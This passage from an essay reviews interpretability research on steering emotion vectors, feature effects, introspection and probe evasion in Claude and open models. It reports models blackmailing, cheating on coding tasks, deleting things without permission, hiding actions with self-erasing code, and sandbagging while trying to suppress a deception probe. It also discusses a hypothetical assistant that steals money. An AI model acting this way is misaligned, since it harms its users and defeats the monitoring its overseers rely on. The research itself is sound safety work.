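Without steering, the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs of that scenario. In one of the programming tasks, it cheated 30% of the time without steering, always when steered towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and never when steered away from it.

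These effects are large and fit the correlations the researchers had found. Among six versions of the blackmail prompt, those that produced more blackmail also tended to have a higher "desperate" reading before the model began to write. So the direction is active in relevant situations and can change whether the model blackmails, but that doesn't show how much of the original 22% blackmail rate it caused.

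Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate, but the rate fell at higher strengths. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The researchers didn't count these cases as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate did not always mean better behaviour.

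Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few moral reservations. A monitor that detects only distress might miss a model in that state.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether a probe's correlations predict the effects of steering. They had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to rate each one. Then they steered with 35 emotions, one at a time, while the model read half of the activities. Steering with an emotion usually moved the ratings in the direction predicted by that emotion's correlation with ratings in the unsteered model (the correlation between predictions and effects was 0.85). This suggests that probe readings can help identify causes, at least for stated preferences.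 However, they steered at a strength of 0.5, ten times what sharply changed the blackmail rate.

### Emotions or situations?

A direction can change behaviour without representing the concept it is named after. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the emotion vectors may be proxies for representations of situations. People often describe someone who is trapped with few options as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly capture that situation. The situation, rather than the emotion associated with it, might then cause the model to cheat.

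Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" reading rose while the model was stuck on a difficult task and fell once it found a way forward, even an illegitimate one. In one case, the model tried to prove something unprovable, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this hard to explain if the vectors track emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers, so the example doesn't clearly favour either view.

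Steering the model towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions, such as deleting something without permission, more common. Steering towards unpleasant emotions made them less common, but so did steering towards traits such as perfectionism, which is not an emotion. Peiris suggests that "paranoid" and "perfectionist" both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating but left no visible signs of desperation in the text. Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation did not cause the cheating, but this part of the argument is weaker because a representation could affect a choice without affecting the wording. Elsewhere, Peiris describes the same steering as changing the tone of the output but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

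Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic's report describes features for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but no emotion readings. If the emotion probes stay flat while the concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Peiris also proposes the reverse check, testing whether features related to cheating become active before "desperate" does in the programming tasks.

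These tests could show what emotion probes miss, but Peiris acknowledges that they could not show what causes the behaviour. To find the cause, researchers might change the emotion while holding the situation's features constant, then change the features while holding the emotion constant. The steering results remain valid under both explanations, since both predict that the vectors can change behaviour. The disagreement matters most in new situations, where the emotion and the circumstances may no longer occur together.

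### Which features affect behaviour?

A model may contain many features that look alike but have very different effects. Anthropic's May 2026 research update describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When someone asks what colour grass is, both become active, but only suppressing the second changes the answer, from "green" to "red".

The two features differ in their effects because the first mostly feeds into later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design, while the second feeds into later features for naming colours. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer when the question was about the numerical code for green, so it can affect what the model writes, but it was not doing so in the question about grass.

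The researchers tested whether these downstream connections help to predict which feature will matter. They made ten groups of three to five similar features, of which only one changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the researchers scored its rankings as

score = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus averaged 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Adding the downstream connections improved the average to 0.381, and adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

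The researchers also applied the method to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail test and refuses to take part. Most connected to later features about discussing desperation. One connected to features about acting on desperation, and only that one led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

This comes close to the distinction between thinking of an act and being inclined to do it. If the result held more widely, a developer could prioritize features that contribute to action over those that contribute to description. But the researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it can't show how often the method would identify the dangerous feature.

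### Does a model disown words put in its mouth?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something like an intrusive thought in Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually said it was an accident.

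Next, he added the "bread" direction to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model then often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Adding the direction for a random word did not have this effect, nor did adding "bread" only after the inserted answer. So the model seems to check an answer against what it was representing beforehand. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

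*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which the model compares the answer with its own earlier prediction. This check would be useful because people sometimes try to get around a model's safety training by writing the start of its reply.

The experiment may measure ownership, in the narrow sense of whether the model treats words as its own. It doesn't measure endorsement, because a mother can know that a thought of hurting her baby is hers and still reject it.

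The measure could even raise false alarms about a well-behaved model. Suppose the accounts assistant considers theft and is about to refuse when researchers insert "I have moved the money to my own account" into its reply. Because its representation of theft was already active, the assistant might be more likely to accept the sentence as its own. Researchers could better test endorsement by giving the assistant a chance to reverse the transfer and checking whether it does.

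### How reliable are a model's reports about itself?

In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Even with the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials. The released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that models often add details about their experience that nobody can check.

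Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among Qwen's coherent answers, the detection rate reached 54% at the best layer, but the rate of correctly naming the concept did not exceed 14% at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was.

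Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where its reports about itself stood out, in 29% of coherent answers it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so the researchers think some of the detections are real.

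The results on inserted words are somewhat more encouraging because the content mattered there. "Bread" changed the model's answer, while a random word did not. But a model disposed to steal could still deny that it meant to, so a developer would learn more from how the answer changes when researchers alter earlier activations than from the answer alone.

### Can models control their own representations?

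Lindsey also told models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. As in the J-lens experiment, telling the model not to think about the word made its representation less active but did not remove it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think about it.

A 2026 replication found the same difference in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with no clear trend by size. Since the difference appears even in very small models, it may come from a simple mechanism that marks some words as worth attending to, rather than from anything like self-awareness.

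Such control would be dangerous if it let a model hide its intentions from a probe. The replication tested this by telling two Qwen models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and conceal that they were doing so. Some prompts also described the deception probe and told the models to suppress its signal. The models still gave wrong answers, but none of the instructions lowered the probe's score. More capable models might be better at evading the probe, particularly if training rewarded them for avoiding detection.

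### From "can cause" to "does cause here"

Researchers often steer a model with stronger activations than it would produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create activations unlike any that occur naturally. These activations can be harmless, but they can also switch on pathways that are dormant in ordinary use. The result might then seem to confirm a theory about the model when the intervention caused it.

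Steering can also affect much more than the intended concept. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering made Qwen models produce Chinese words and a Gemma model produce emoji. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger turned it into garbled swearing. If a model stops stealing because it can no longer write a coherent instruction, researchers have learned little about its goals.

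Researchers can check for some of these problems. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its altered activations with the natural variation between trials and found that the altered activations remained similar in direction and length.

Researchers could also avoid pushing a reading past its normal level. Steering away from "desperate" subtracts a fixed amount, which may leave the model much less desperate than it would ever be in ordinary use. Setting the reading to a typical value is gentler:

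*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* − *m*) *v*

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average reading along it in similar but harmless conversations. Suppose the accounts assistant's theft reading is 3 just before it steals and *m* is 1, so the formula lowers the reading by 2. If thefts then fall from 20% of runs to 5%, while equally large changes along random directions leave them near 20%, the raised reading was probably contributing to the thefts in that situation.

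If an intervention doesn't change the model's behavior, the representation may still matter. The model could have the same information elsewhere, or later layers could restore what the researchers removed. In Nadaf's experiments, a tendency towards misalignment remained after three attempts to edit it out.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control behaviour, but that showing a model represents a concept requires further evidence, such as the same direction working on different kinds of data. Gemma's reversed responses after the chakras conversation show that a direction can fail to generalise even within one model.

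A stable goal should also affect many different choices, and one swap experiment suggests how to test for this. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly active.

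If the accounts assistant had a goal of moving money to a certain account, researchers could try replacing its representation of that account with its representation of another account. If only the destination of the transfer changed, the representation might be affecting only the final step. If the assistant also changed which records it altered and which approvals it sought, and did so in new conversations with different companies, that would be much better evidence that one lasting goal was guiding all of these actions.
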